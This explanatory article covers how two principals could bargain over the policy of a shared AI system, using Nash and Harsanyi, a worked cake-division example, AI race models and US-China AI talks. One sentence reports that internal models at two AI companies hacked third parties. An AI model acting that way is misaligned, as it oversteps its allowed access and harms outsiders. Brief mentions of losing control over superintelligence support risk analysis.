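# How two parties can agree on what a shared AI system should pursue: efficiency, fairness and bargaining

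## Two principals, one AI system: the problem and the basic ideas

Two parties who want an AI system to act for them can each get their own, or they can get one together. A shared system needs a rule for what to do when its owners want different things, and both owners have to accept that rule before the system starts operating. The theory of how they can agree on a rule comes mostly from economics, particularly bargaining theory, the study of how parties divide the gains from cooperating. Since 2017, AI researchers have applied this theory to jointly owned AI systems.

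A *principal* is a party, such as a person, company or state, on whose behalf the AI system acts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes a couple who buy a domestic robot and then give it conflicting commands. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) adds a web-based security system that several companies or nations share instead of each deploying its own. Both papers also discuss two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together or build rival ones. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most present assistants treat one user's instructions as the only source of authority, so few suit any of these cases.

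Governments already face a version of this choice. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, and later lifted the restriction. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describe the strategies open to countries that depend on American models. Some governments want their own national models, while others argue for pooling resources to build frontier models (the most capable kind) together. Alternatives to pooling also include controlling a part of the supply chain that the leading countries cannot do without. Countries that did pool their resources would have to agree on what the shared system does.

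### Why share a system at all

Critch studied this problem because of the danger of an arms race. If two nations cannot agree on what a joint system should do, each may prefer to build its own, and the competition leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch concludes that there is little point in asking whose values a joint system ought to serve unless both parties prefer joint ownership to separate ownership, because otherwise nobody will build it. Parties are also more likely to break off talks if they find the bargaining difficult, so a better method of bargaining could lead to a shared system even if neither side's goals change.

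The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, announced his result in *New paper* and explained why rival developers might need such a method. The institute thought that developers already had strong reasons to cooperate, because whether a superintelligent system reliably holds any group's values matters far more than whose values it holds. But developers disagree about how hard it is to give a system the intended values, and those who think it is easy have less reason to hold back. A joint policy that each side prefers to racing would give both a clearer incentive to cooperate.

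Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls the problem "multi/single delegation", meaning that multiple stakeholders delegate to a single system. It also gives a second argument for sharing. Two groups might each accept some risk to the public to advance their own cause, but a disaster would hurt both, so a system they govern together has two parties with a reason to protect the public. The paper also lists drawbacks: companies that share control may collude against everyone else, institutions that depend on one another may fail together, and a larger governing body may leave nobody feeling responsible.

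All of this is reasoning about incentives, without evidence from actual negotiations over a shared system. It also focuses on one obstacle, disagreement about what the system should do. Two states might agree on that and still build separate systems because neither trusts the other not to interfere with a shared one later. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually keep some control over a system after its creation, but leave that problem to later work.

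### The cake example

Critch and Russell explain the theory with a small example, which Desai, Critch and Russell reuse in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). Alice and Bob own a robot that can give a whole cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or give them half each. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. In the original example, Alice and Bob expect cakes of different colours, which changes what they should agree to. In the simpler case, considered first, both think the cake is equally likely to be red or green, and neither cares which it is.

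The numbers 0, 20 and 30 are utilities. A *utility* measures how much a principal values an outcome, on a scale where the principal prefers the option with the higher expected utility (the average over the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets out the conditions under which such numbers exist. Roughly, a person must be able to rank any two prospects, must rank them consistently, and must not mind swapping a prize in a lottery for an equally good one.

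Alice's 20 for half a cake therefore means that she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-in-three chance of a whole one, because two thirds of 30 is 20. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying all of Alice's numbers by ten, or adding five to each, would describe the same preferences. So although Alice and Bob both assign 20 to half a cake, they would not necessarily enjoy it equally, and a fairness rule that compares their numbers directly needs further justification.

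A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the system does after every possible history of observations and actions. The robot observes only the cake's colour and then takes one action, so a deterministic policy specifies one division for a red cake and one for a green cake. With three possible divisions for each colour, there are nine such policies. The robot can also pick a policy by lottery at the start and follow it throughout, which is called *policy mixing*.

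Every policy gives Alice one expected utility and Bob another, so it corresponds to a point on a graph with Alice's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The *feasible set* is all the points that some policy can achieve. The three plain divisions are the points (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). Lotteries between them can achieve every point on or inside the triangle they form, so the feasible set is a solid triangle. Nash assumed that feasible sets are convex, meaning that they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points, because a lottery between two available agreements is also an available agreement.

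The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities the principals get if talks fail. If the robot then stays in its box and nobody eats any cake, the disagreement point is (0, 0). Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, defines a bargaining problem using only a feasible set and a disagreement point. Both Nash and Roth include the disagreement point in the feasible set, which makes sense if the parties can always agree to do nothing. In the cake example, this adds a fourth corner to the figure at (0, 0) and leaves the upper edge unchanged.

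### Policies that waste nothing

A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. Let A(π) and B(π) be the expected utilities that a policy π gives Alice and Bob. Then π is Pareto-optimal if every policy π′ with A(π′) > A(π) has B(π′) < B(π), and every policy π′ with B(π′) > B(π) has A(π′) < A(π). Five policies for the robot show how the test works.

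| Policy | Alice | Bob | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 | Yes |
| Coin toss: whole cake to Alice, or half each | 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Coin toss: whole cake to Alice, or whole cake to Bob | 15 | 15 | No |

The last policy fails because half each gives both of them 20, which is more than 15. The policy "red cakes to Alice, green cakes to Bob" fails in the same way. As long as Alice and Bob agree about the odds, using the cake's colour to decide who gets it has no advantage over tossing a coin.

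The *Pareto frontier* is the edge of the feasible set formed by the Pareto-optimal policies. For the cake, it consists of two straight lines that meet at (20, 20). The first runs from (30, 0) to (20, 20), and along it Bob gains two points for each point Alice loses. The second runs from (20, 20) to (0, 30), and along it Bob gains only half a point for each point Alice loses. With *a* for Alice's utility and *b* for Bob's, the first line is 2*a* + *b* = 60 and the second is *a* + 2*b* = 60. The frontier bends at (20, 20) because the first half of the cake is worth 20 to each of them and the second half only 10 more.

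Desai and colleagues judge Pareto optimality *ex ante*, before the system has acted, rather than *ex post*, once the outcome is known. Even this small example shows the difference. Under the lottery worth (25, 10), Bob has an even chance of getting no cake, and he may well complain if that happens. Nash accepted such agreements and noted that a fair bargain might use chance to decide which of the two gains in the end.

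Critch's paper and the one by Desai and colleagues define Pareto optimality slightly more loosely. They rule a policy out only if some other policy is better for *both* principals. This makes no difference in the cake example, but it would if Alice were full after half a cake and so valued a whole one at 20 too. Giving her the whole cake would then produce (20, 0). No policy could give Alice more, so this one would pass the looser test, even though splitting the cake equally would give Bob 20 and leave Alice no worse off. Critch and Russell's stricter definition, given in symbols above, rules it out.

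### Why efficiency is not enough

The policy "give Alice the whole cake" is Pareto-optimal, because giving Bob anything means giving Alice less than the whole cake at least some of the time, which takes her below 30. The same holds for two states and a powerful AI system. Critch observes that maximising one player's utility with no regard for the other is Pareto-optimal, and that nobody would expect two nations to agree on it. Efficiency rules out wasteful policies but leaves the whole frontier, including both extremes.

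The disagreement point rules out some more agreements. Suppose that without a deal Alice and Bob would scramble for the cake, with equal chances that Alice gets it all, Bob gets it all, or it is ruined. Each can expect 10 without an agreement, so neither should accept less. Economists call this requirement *individual rationality*. As Roth notes, it neither implies Pareto optimality nor follows from it. Giving Alice the whole cake is Pareto optimal, but it leaves Bob worse off than the scramble would. Tossing a coin for the whole cake gives each of them an expected 15, which is better than the scramble but 5 less than each would get from cutting the cake in half.

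Applying both requirements leaves the part of the frontier from (25, 10) through (20, 20) to (10, 25). Alice prefers one end and Bob the other. To settle on one point, they need a *bargaining solution*, a rule that picks one agreement from a feasible set and a disagreement point. Half each looks like the obvious answer here only because Alice and Bob have the same utilities, the same fallback and the same options. If Bob had a better fallback, or if the second half of the cake mattered as much to him as the first, they would need an argument for whichever point they chose.

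### Where the ideas come from

The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its modern form in 1950. He considered cases such as trade between two states and wage talks between an employer and a union, and asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each side. He assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each with full knowledge of what the other wants. He then showed that a few conditions on a fair bargain single out one point of the feasible set.

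In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi asked how an impartial planner should combine the utilities of several people. As Mongin (1994) states the result, a planner who handles risk consistently, and who is indifferent between outcomes whenever all of those people are, must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities. For a shared AI system, this suggests multiplying each principal's utility by a fixed weight and having the system maximise the total.

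Critch combined the two approaches in 2017 and added features that distinguish a jointly owned machine from a one-off bargain. The machine acts repeatedly, it makes observations after the principals have signed the agreement, and the principals may have different expectations about what it will observe. When their expectations differ, fixed weights can leave both principals worse off than they need to be. Critch kept the strong idealisation that each principal knows what the other believes, and treated Pareto optimality as only a first requirement. Critch's open problems included respecting each side's fallback, reaching a particular point on the frontier, and getting the parties to report their beliefs and wishes honestly.

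Two principals who want to share an AI system first estimate what each would get without a deal, since that limits what either will accept. They then identify the policies under which neither could do better without the other doing worse, and choose a fair one among them. If they expect different things to happen, they must decide how far the system should favour whoever turns out to be right. If each has private information, they need a procedure that does not reward lying. After that, they have to finish negotiating, build a system that follows the chosen policy, and keep to the agreement when one of them comes to regret it.

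## Working out what each side gets without a deal

Before Alice and Bob discuss how the robot will divide the cake, each has to estimate what they would get if they didn't buy the robot together. Neither should accept less than that, so the two estimates determine which part of the Pareto frontier is open to negotiation.

Suppose that Alice could build a lesser system on her own, worth 15 to her, and that Bob would get nothing without her. The disagreement point is then (15, 0). Individual rationality requires an agreement to give Alice at least 15 and Bob at least 0. Only Alice's requirement excludes any policies, because no division gives Bob less than 0. It excludes the policies that favour Bob most. Between half the cake each and the whole cake for Bob, the frontier follows the line *a* + 2*b* = 60, so when Alice gets 15, Bob gets 22.5. The robot can achieve this with a lottery that splits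 the cake equally with probability 3/4 and gives Bob all of it with probability 1/4. The acceptable part of the frontier runs from (15, 22.5) through (20, 20) to (30, 0).

At either end of this range one party gains nothing, so both will want more than the minimum. Bob has no reason to help pay for a robot that always gives Alice the whole cake. An even split is well inside the range and leaves Alice 5 points better off than her own system would.

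A better alternative can also rule out a deal. If Alice's own system were worth 22 to her, she would reject half each. If Bob also had an alternative worth 18 to him, no deal could match both alternatives. That would require 2*a* + *b* to be at least 2 × 22 + 18 = 62, and no policy for the shared robot gets it above 60, so they should build separately.

### Estimating the disagreement point

Alice's 15 is an expected utility, so she has to work it out from probabilities. If she thinks her own robot has a three-in-four chance of getting her half a cake, and would otherwise get her nothing, the robot is worth ¾ × 20 = 15 to her. She also has to subtract the robot's cost, measured on the same scale as the cake.

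Her estimate also depends on what Bob would do. If he would fight her for the cake, or send his own robot to fetch it, her robot is worth less to her. The no-deal outcome is therefore a prediction about how both parties would behave, and different predictions change which agreements both would accept.

| Without a deal | Disagreement point | Acceptable frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets a robot or any cake | (0, 0) | (0, 30) to (30, 0) |
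| Alice builds a lesser robot and Bob has none | (15, 0) | (15, 22.5) to (30, 0) |
| Alice and Bob scramble for the cake | (10, 10) | (10, 25) to (25, 10) |
| Alice builds a lesser robot and Bob rents an unreliable one, worth 10 to him | (15, 10) | (15, 22.5) to (25, 10) |

Without a deal, a couple who cannot afford a robot separately can reasonably expect to have none. States have other options, because they can already buy access to capable AI or try to build their own. Very few states could build a frontier model alone, however. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training runs could need cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which only the richest companies and states could afford.

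Most parties would have to buy from somebody else, and that seller may stop supplying them. In June 2026, the US restricted Anthropic's models three days after the company released Fable 5, and Anthropic then withdrew that model from public availability altogether (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users. A foreign buyer has to discount the value of a purchased system for that risk. In the last row of the table, for example, Bob rents a robot that would be worth 20 to him but expects to be able to use it only half the time.

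Optimism distorts these estimates. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Two states could therefore go to war, each expecting to win. The same mistake can prevent a deal over the cake. If Alice and Bob each believe they have a three-in-four chance of winning a scramble for the whole cake, each values the scramble at 22.5 and refuses half each. At least one of them is wrong, because their chances of winning cannot add up to more than one.

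### Threats, and spending on leverage

Nash returned to bargaining in 1953 with *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which treats the disagreement point as something the parties choose. In his model, each party first announces a threat, meaning what it will do if talks fail. Each then states the utility it demands. If some agreement can satisfy both demands, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. A party therefore chooses its threat for its effect on the final agreement, and it may gain from a threat that would hurt both sides if carried out.

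Suppose Bob could sabotage Alice's lesser robot, cutting its value to her from 15 to 5 but losing 2 himself. If he threatens to do so and Alice believes him, the disagreement point moves from (15, 0) to (5, −2), and the most Bob can get from an agreement Alice would accept rises from 22.5 to 27.5. But once talks have failed, Bob would rather not carry out the threat and lose 2 points. Nash assumed that something compels the parties to act on their threats, because threats have little effect otherwise. If Alice knows that nothing compels Bob, the disagreement point stays at (15, 0).

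Building a real alternative is more believable than threatening sabotage, and it can benefit the builder even if it is never used. Suppose that neither party has an alternative and they are about to agree on 20 points each. Before the talks, Alice gives up 1 point to build her own system, which shifts the agreement to 22 points for her and 16 for Bob. She ends up with 21 and never switches the system on. If they had agreed at the start on 21 for Alice and 18 for Bob, she would have done equally well and he would have had 2 points more. How far the agreement shifts depends on the fairness rule they use. If Bob can also build a system, both may do so and cancel out each other's advantage, leaving them with 19 points each.

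A government can have the same motive for funding a national model that is worse than the ones it could buy. It can also gain leverage by weakening the other side's alternative. Belfield proposes that only countries whose regulation meets international standards should be able to import advanced AI chips, and suggests access to chips as a reason to join a project led by the US and its allies. A country that refused to join would then have to do without the chips. Parties may also try to gain leverage by overstating what their alternatives are worth, which is a problem of private information.

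### A race as the alternative

For two states with comparable resources, the most worrying alternative to a shared system is a race to build separate ones. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016) describes a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds another team winning.

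The model is easy to solve for two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the other team would have to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*, and its expected payoff would be roughly *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Staying behind is at least as good when *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake. If *d* is larger than *e*, the leader can choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. If the enmity is 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

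These payoffs can serve as a disagreement point. With enmity of 0.5, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the other team. Each team would do better to concede to a rival that takes full precautions, which would give it 0.5. With enmity of 1, conceding is worth nothing and the leader prefers to race. Whether two states should prefer a deal therefore depends heavily on how much each would mind living with the other's system.

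Surprisingly, the danger in the model also increases when the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a problem for negotiators, who need that information to estimate their disagreement point. But the model is deliberately simple and leaves out wars, sabotage and any chance to change course along the way.

More recent arguments concern whether a race would leave both states worse off than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race is extremely dangerous under two assumptions its advocates make: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. A state that was falling behind might attack its rival's data centres before the system was finished. Both states would have less time to learn how to control a system able to defeat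 any army. Even a successful project would give a handful of people enormous power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a "trust dilemma". In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching what the other does, and it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This conclusion depends on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 12 instead of 2, each state would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

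A trust dilemma has two plausible disagreement points. If talks over a shared system fail and both states then race, they get (1, 1), and almost any shared system would be an improvement. If they can hold back without a shared system, they get (10, 10), and a shared system has to offer more than that. Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could rationally race despite the danger. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. The US will then build unless it can verify Chinese restraint well enough to lower the second figure below 10%.

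Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state is an enormous risk. But they note that the US did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that tension over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make an AI race more dangerous. They worry most about losing control of the technology. They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American attempt to get there first could provoke China into racing.

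US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent holds the opposite view of China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said in September 2026. The Center for American Progress quotes this remark in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) and argues that the two governments should test the assumption by discussing how to slow frontier development together. It believes self-interest could be enough without trust, because an uncontrollable AI system would also threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. This is an inference about Chinese motives, but Bessent's claim is no better supported. The behaviour of American companies is mixed evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked third parties, but largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards.

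### What the US and China are discussing

Official talks between the two countries do not concern a shared system. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, mainly its military uses, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing advanced models while continuing to compete, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

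After the meeting, Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) also reports that the US had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week, and that the two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December. As of late November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

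In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had similarly modestly recommended that technical experts exchange practices for reducing risk, without the two sides trading concessions. Such exchanges could still affect a later negotiation over a shared system. If incident warnings and better testing make separate systems safer, both countries' alternatives to a deal improve, and a shared system has to offer more to be worth joining.

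### One policy, two versions or two systems

Two parties can cooperate on AI without having one system follow a single policy for both. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, with both governments directing their AI investment into the merged lab. The lab would train one base model and fine-tune two versions of it, one for each country's values and political context. The countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

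Goldstein and Salib start from the fact that one country can use a model without leaving less of it for the other. If the leader in a race shared its best model, the race would be over. But neither country could trust the other to hand over its best model instead of an inferior one. A joint lab avoids this problem as long as it remains the best in the world, because both countries then have the best model. A government could still secretly fund a better lab of its own, so the parties would need a way to verify that neither was doing so.

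Unlike the model itself, computing power used by one country is unavailable to the other, so the equal split has to satisfy individual rationality: each country must do at least as well as it would without a deal. Bessent told an interviewer in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If so, the US could reject an equal split, just as Alice would reject half the cake if her own system were worth 22. Goldstein and Salib would reply that going without a deal is worth less to the US than it looks, because a race could end in war or in the loss of control over AI.

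Whether the parties should share a policy or only divide the resources depends largely on whether their goals are *separable*, meaning that each party cares only about what happens with its own share. Alice and Bob's goals are separable in the simple version of the example. If they split the cake in half and each has a separate robot serve their half, they get (20, 20), the same as with a shared robot that cuts the cake in half. If separate robots cost no more, Alice and Bob lose nothing by using them and don't have to agree on a joint policy. Two countries that want AI mainly for their own hospitals and schools are in a similar position.

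Sharing has an advantage when the parties would otherwise duplicate work. Suppose making any robot safe uses up 4 points. Two owners of separate robots end up with 16 each, while two owners who share one robot split the 4 points and get 18 each. The risk of accidents can also favour sharing. If a failure of either robot would harm both people, and each robot has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 19% with two robots and 10% with one. The joint lab would get part of this benefit by doing its safety work on a common base model, although a flaw in that model could affect both versions.

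Some decisions cannot be divided. A couple with one living room can set the thermostat to only one temperature, and if each has a robot with different instructions, the robots will keep changing the setting. Two countries deciding whether to try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight would have the same difficulty, because they share one atmosphere. If Alice and Bob could not cut their cake, separate robots might scramble for it and sometimes ruin it. The scramble is worth 10 to each owner on average. A shared robot could instead toss a coin and give the whole cake to the winner, which is worth 15 to each on average.

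## What objective weights settle, and what they leave open

Once Alice and Bob know what each would get without a deal, they need a way to tell the robot which efficient policy to follow. The usual method is to give it a single objective. The robot multiplies Alice's utility by *w*₁ and Bob's by *w*₂, adds the results, and follows the policy with the highest expected total. *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the *objective weights*, scaled so that they add up to 1.

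The ratio of the weights works like an exchange rate. With weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, the robot will take up to 1.5 points from Bob to give Alice one more. Parties who agree on this rate still have more to agree on, because the same weights can lead to very different divisions of the cake.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for a weighted sum is Harsanyi's theorem about an impartial planner, from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with a unanimity condition. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the planner must rank the first at least as high as the second, and strictly higher if someone strictly prefers it. When the planner and the individuals all handle risk consistently, this condition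 ensures that the planner's ranking follows a weighted sum with positive weights.

To see why, imagine an arbitrator who ranks the robot's possible policies. When Alice and Bob are both indifferent between two policies, the arbitrator must be indifferent too, so the arbitrator's utility for a policy can depend only on Alice's utility *a* and Bob's utility *b*. The arbitrator's utility for a lottery must also be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. Only a function of the form *k* + *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* always meets this condition. Both weights are positive because the arbitrator must prefer a policy whenever one person prefers it and the other doesn't oppose it.

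Suppose the arbitrator rates half each at 20 and the whole cake for Alice at 18. The robot then learns a new cut that is worth 25 to Alice and 10 to Bob. A coin toss between the two older divisions is worth the same to each of them, so both are indifferent between the toss and the new cut. The arbitrator rates the coin toss at 19 and so has to rate the new cut at 19 too.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) use the same kind of indifference to prove the theorem, and note that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake that later authors had to work around. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), an overall ranking that only slightly violates unanimity is still close to a weighted sum.

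As Peitler and Schlag point out, Harsanyi showed that weights must exist but not what they are. The theorem also assumes a consistent overall ranking of every possible lottery. Alice and Bob may have no such ranking, and they don't need one just to agree on a single policy.

### Why every efficient policy has weights

Critch and Russell derive weights without assuming a group ranking. According to their lemma, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes the weighted total for some pair of nonnegative weights. They assume that policies can be mixed, which makes the feasible set convex.

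One half of the proof starts from a Pareto-optimal policy worth *p* to Alice and *q* to Bob. On the graph of utilities, the points better for both of them fill the quadrant above and to the right of (*p*, *q*). Because the policy is Pareto-optimal, no feasible point lies inside this quadrant. The feasible set and the quadrant are both convex, so a straight line separates them. The line passes through (*p*, *q*), because that point is both feasible and the corner of the quadrant. It cannot slope upwards, or it would enter the quadrant. Its equation is therefore *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* = *c*, with neither weight negative. Every feasible point lies on or below the line, so no policy has a higher weighted total than the one at (*p*, *q*).

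Mathematicians call this a *supporting line*. For the half-each policy, *a* + *b* = 40 is one such line, since it passes through (20, 20) and the two whole-cake policies each total only 30. Other lines through (20, 20) also work, because the frontier has a corner there and a line can tilt considerably without cutting into the set.

The other half of the proof shows that a policy with the highest weighted total is Pareto-optimal if both weights are positive. Any policy that was better for one principal and no worse for the other would have a higher total, which is impossible.

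This last argument fails if one of the weights is zero. Suppose again that Alice is full after half a cake, so she values half a cake and a whole one at 20 each. If Bob's weight is zero, the robot scores 20 whether it gives Alice the whole cake or cuts it in half, so it may leave Bob with nothing. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, separates the two cases. Weights that may be zero guarantee only that no other policy is better for everyone, while positive weights guarantee Pareto optimality in the strict sense. Critch and Russell use the strict definition but allow zero weights, so their lemma needs this correction.

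The parties can exclude zero weights here without losing any Pareto-optimal policy. Grand-Clément proves that when the feasible set is a polygon, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some pair of strictly positive weights. In the original example, Alice gets the whole cake with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, just as she does with weights of 1 and 0.

The objective is much easier to use when Alice and Bob share beliefs. If they assign the same probabilities to everything, the weighted sum of their expected utilities equals the expected value of *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are their utilities for the actual outcome. The robot can then plan as usual, treating this sum as one person's utility function. Grand-Clément notes that standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently. If the two principals have different models of how the world works, even the equally weighted problem is NP-hard,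 meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Weights applied to outcomes would also have to change as evidence comes in.

### How the outcome changes with the weights

Splitting the cake equally always gives a weighted total of 20, because both principals get 20 and the weights add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake yields 30*w*₁, and giving it all to Bob yields 30(1 − *w*₁). Comparing these totals gives the thresholds that Critch and Russell calculate.

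| Alice's weight | Policies with the highest total | Utilities (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob | (0, 30) |
| Exactly 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob, half each, or any lottery between them | The edge from (0, 30) to (20, 20) |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | (20, 20) |
| Exactly 2/3 | Half each, whole cake to Alice, or any lottery between them | The edge from (20, 20) to (30, 0) |
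| Above 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice | (30, 0) |

If Alice persuaded Bob to raise her weight from 0.35 to 0.65, she would gain nothing. With a further increase from 0.66 to 0.67, Bob would lose his entire half of the cake. That half is worth 10 to Alice and 20 to Bob, so the robot gives it to her as soon as her weight is more than twice his.

Adding more decisions makes the jumps smaller only if the trade-offs vary between decisions, for example because Alice cares more about some cakes and Bob about others. If the robot divides a hundred identical cakes, all hundred divisions switch at the same weight. A system that makes many different decisions for two states would probably have a frontier with many short edges, but a single decision with very high stakes would still produce a long edge.

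### Reaching a point between two corners

Suppose Alice's alternative to a deal is to build the lesser robot, worth 15 to her, while Bob has no alternative. They settle on (25, 10), which may not be the fairest point but gives each of them 10 points more than they would get without a deal. This point maximizes the weighted total only if the weights are 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob. With those weights, every point from (20, 20) to (30, 0) has a weighted total of 20, so the robot would meet its objective equally well by cutting the cake in half or giving Alice everything.

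Critch recognised this problem. Choosing weights settles only which edge of the frontier the parties end up on, and they may care a great deal about where on that edge. Part of it may even be unacceptable to one of them. If Bob could instead rent the unreliable robot, which is worth 10 to him, he would reject every point between (25, 10) and (30, 0), where he gets less than 10, although the objective rates those points as highly as the rest of the edge.

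Policy mixing solves this. Let *p* be the probability that the robot gives Alice the whole cake; otherwise, it gives each of them half. Alice's expected utility is 20 + 10*p* and Bob's is 20 − 20*p*. Setting *p* = 1/2 gives the point (25, 10), an even lottery between (20, 20) and (30, 0), while *p* = 0.3 gives (23, 14).

Each party could submit a sealed whole number, and the robot could settle a fifty-fifty lottery by whether the total is odd or even, so that neither party can rig it. Grand-Clément shows that a system can also randomise its actions step by step and give everyone the same expected utilities as a single draw at the start.

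Alice and Bob may not need a draw. If red and green cakes are equally likely, the policy "whole cake to Alice if it is red, half each if it is green" is also worth (25, 10). If the robot divides a cake every week and the utilities add up, it could alternate between the two divisions.

Whichever method they choose, the contract has to require it, because the weighted objective never ranks a lottery above both of its possible results. Peitler and Schlag show that no consistent ranking can. If a ranking puts a coin toss between X and Y strictly above X, it must also put Y above X, because only the chance of getting Y can make the toss better than X. If it also puts the toss strictly above Y, it must put X above Y, which is a contradiction. A lottery can at most tie with both of its possible results for first place. Yet some well-known bargaining solutions, including Nash's, pick a lottery in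 certain problems and reject both of its possible results.

### Making the outcome move smoothly

Critch suggests another way to reach a chosen point: change the principals' utilities very slightly so that the frontier curves and each pair of weights leads to a single point. The adjustment has to depend on the probabilities the robot uses. Changing only the utilities Alice and Bob attach to the three divisions would not be enough, because lotteries between the divisions would still produce a figure with straight sides.

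For example, the robot could subtract *p*² from each principal's expected utility, where *p* is again the probability that Alice gets the whole cake. Near the upper threshold, the weighted total becomes 20 + (30*w*₁ − 20)*p* − *p*², which is highest at *p* = 15*w*₁ − 10. A weight of 0.7 for Alice now gives *p* = 1/2, or (25, 10) in the original utilities. As her weight rises from 0.667 to 0.733, *p* rises steadily from 0 to 1.

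A smaller adjustment interferes less with what the principals want but leaves the outcome more sensitive to the weights. If the robot subtracted only a tenth as much, the whole change would happen between weights of 0.667 and 0.673. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, warn that methods which rely on strong adjustments to the objective may instead produce policies that are not on the frontier.

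Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a smoothed *Tchebycheff objective*. In its basic form, this objective multiplies each principal's shortfall from an ideal expected utility by that principal's weight, and makes the larger result as small as possible. For the cake, the ideal could be 30 for each. With weights of 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, the robot chooses (25, 10), where the weighted shortfalls are 0.8 × 5 and 0.2 × 20, or 4 each. Changing the weights to 0.79 and 0.21 moves the outcome only to about (24.8, 10.4).

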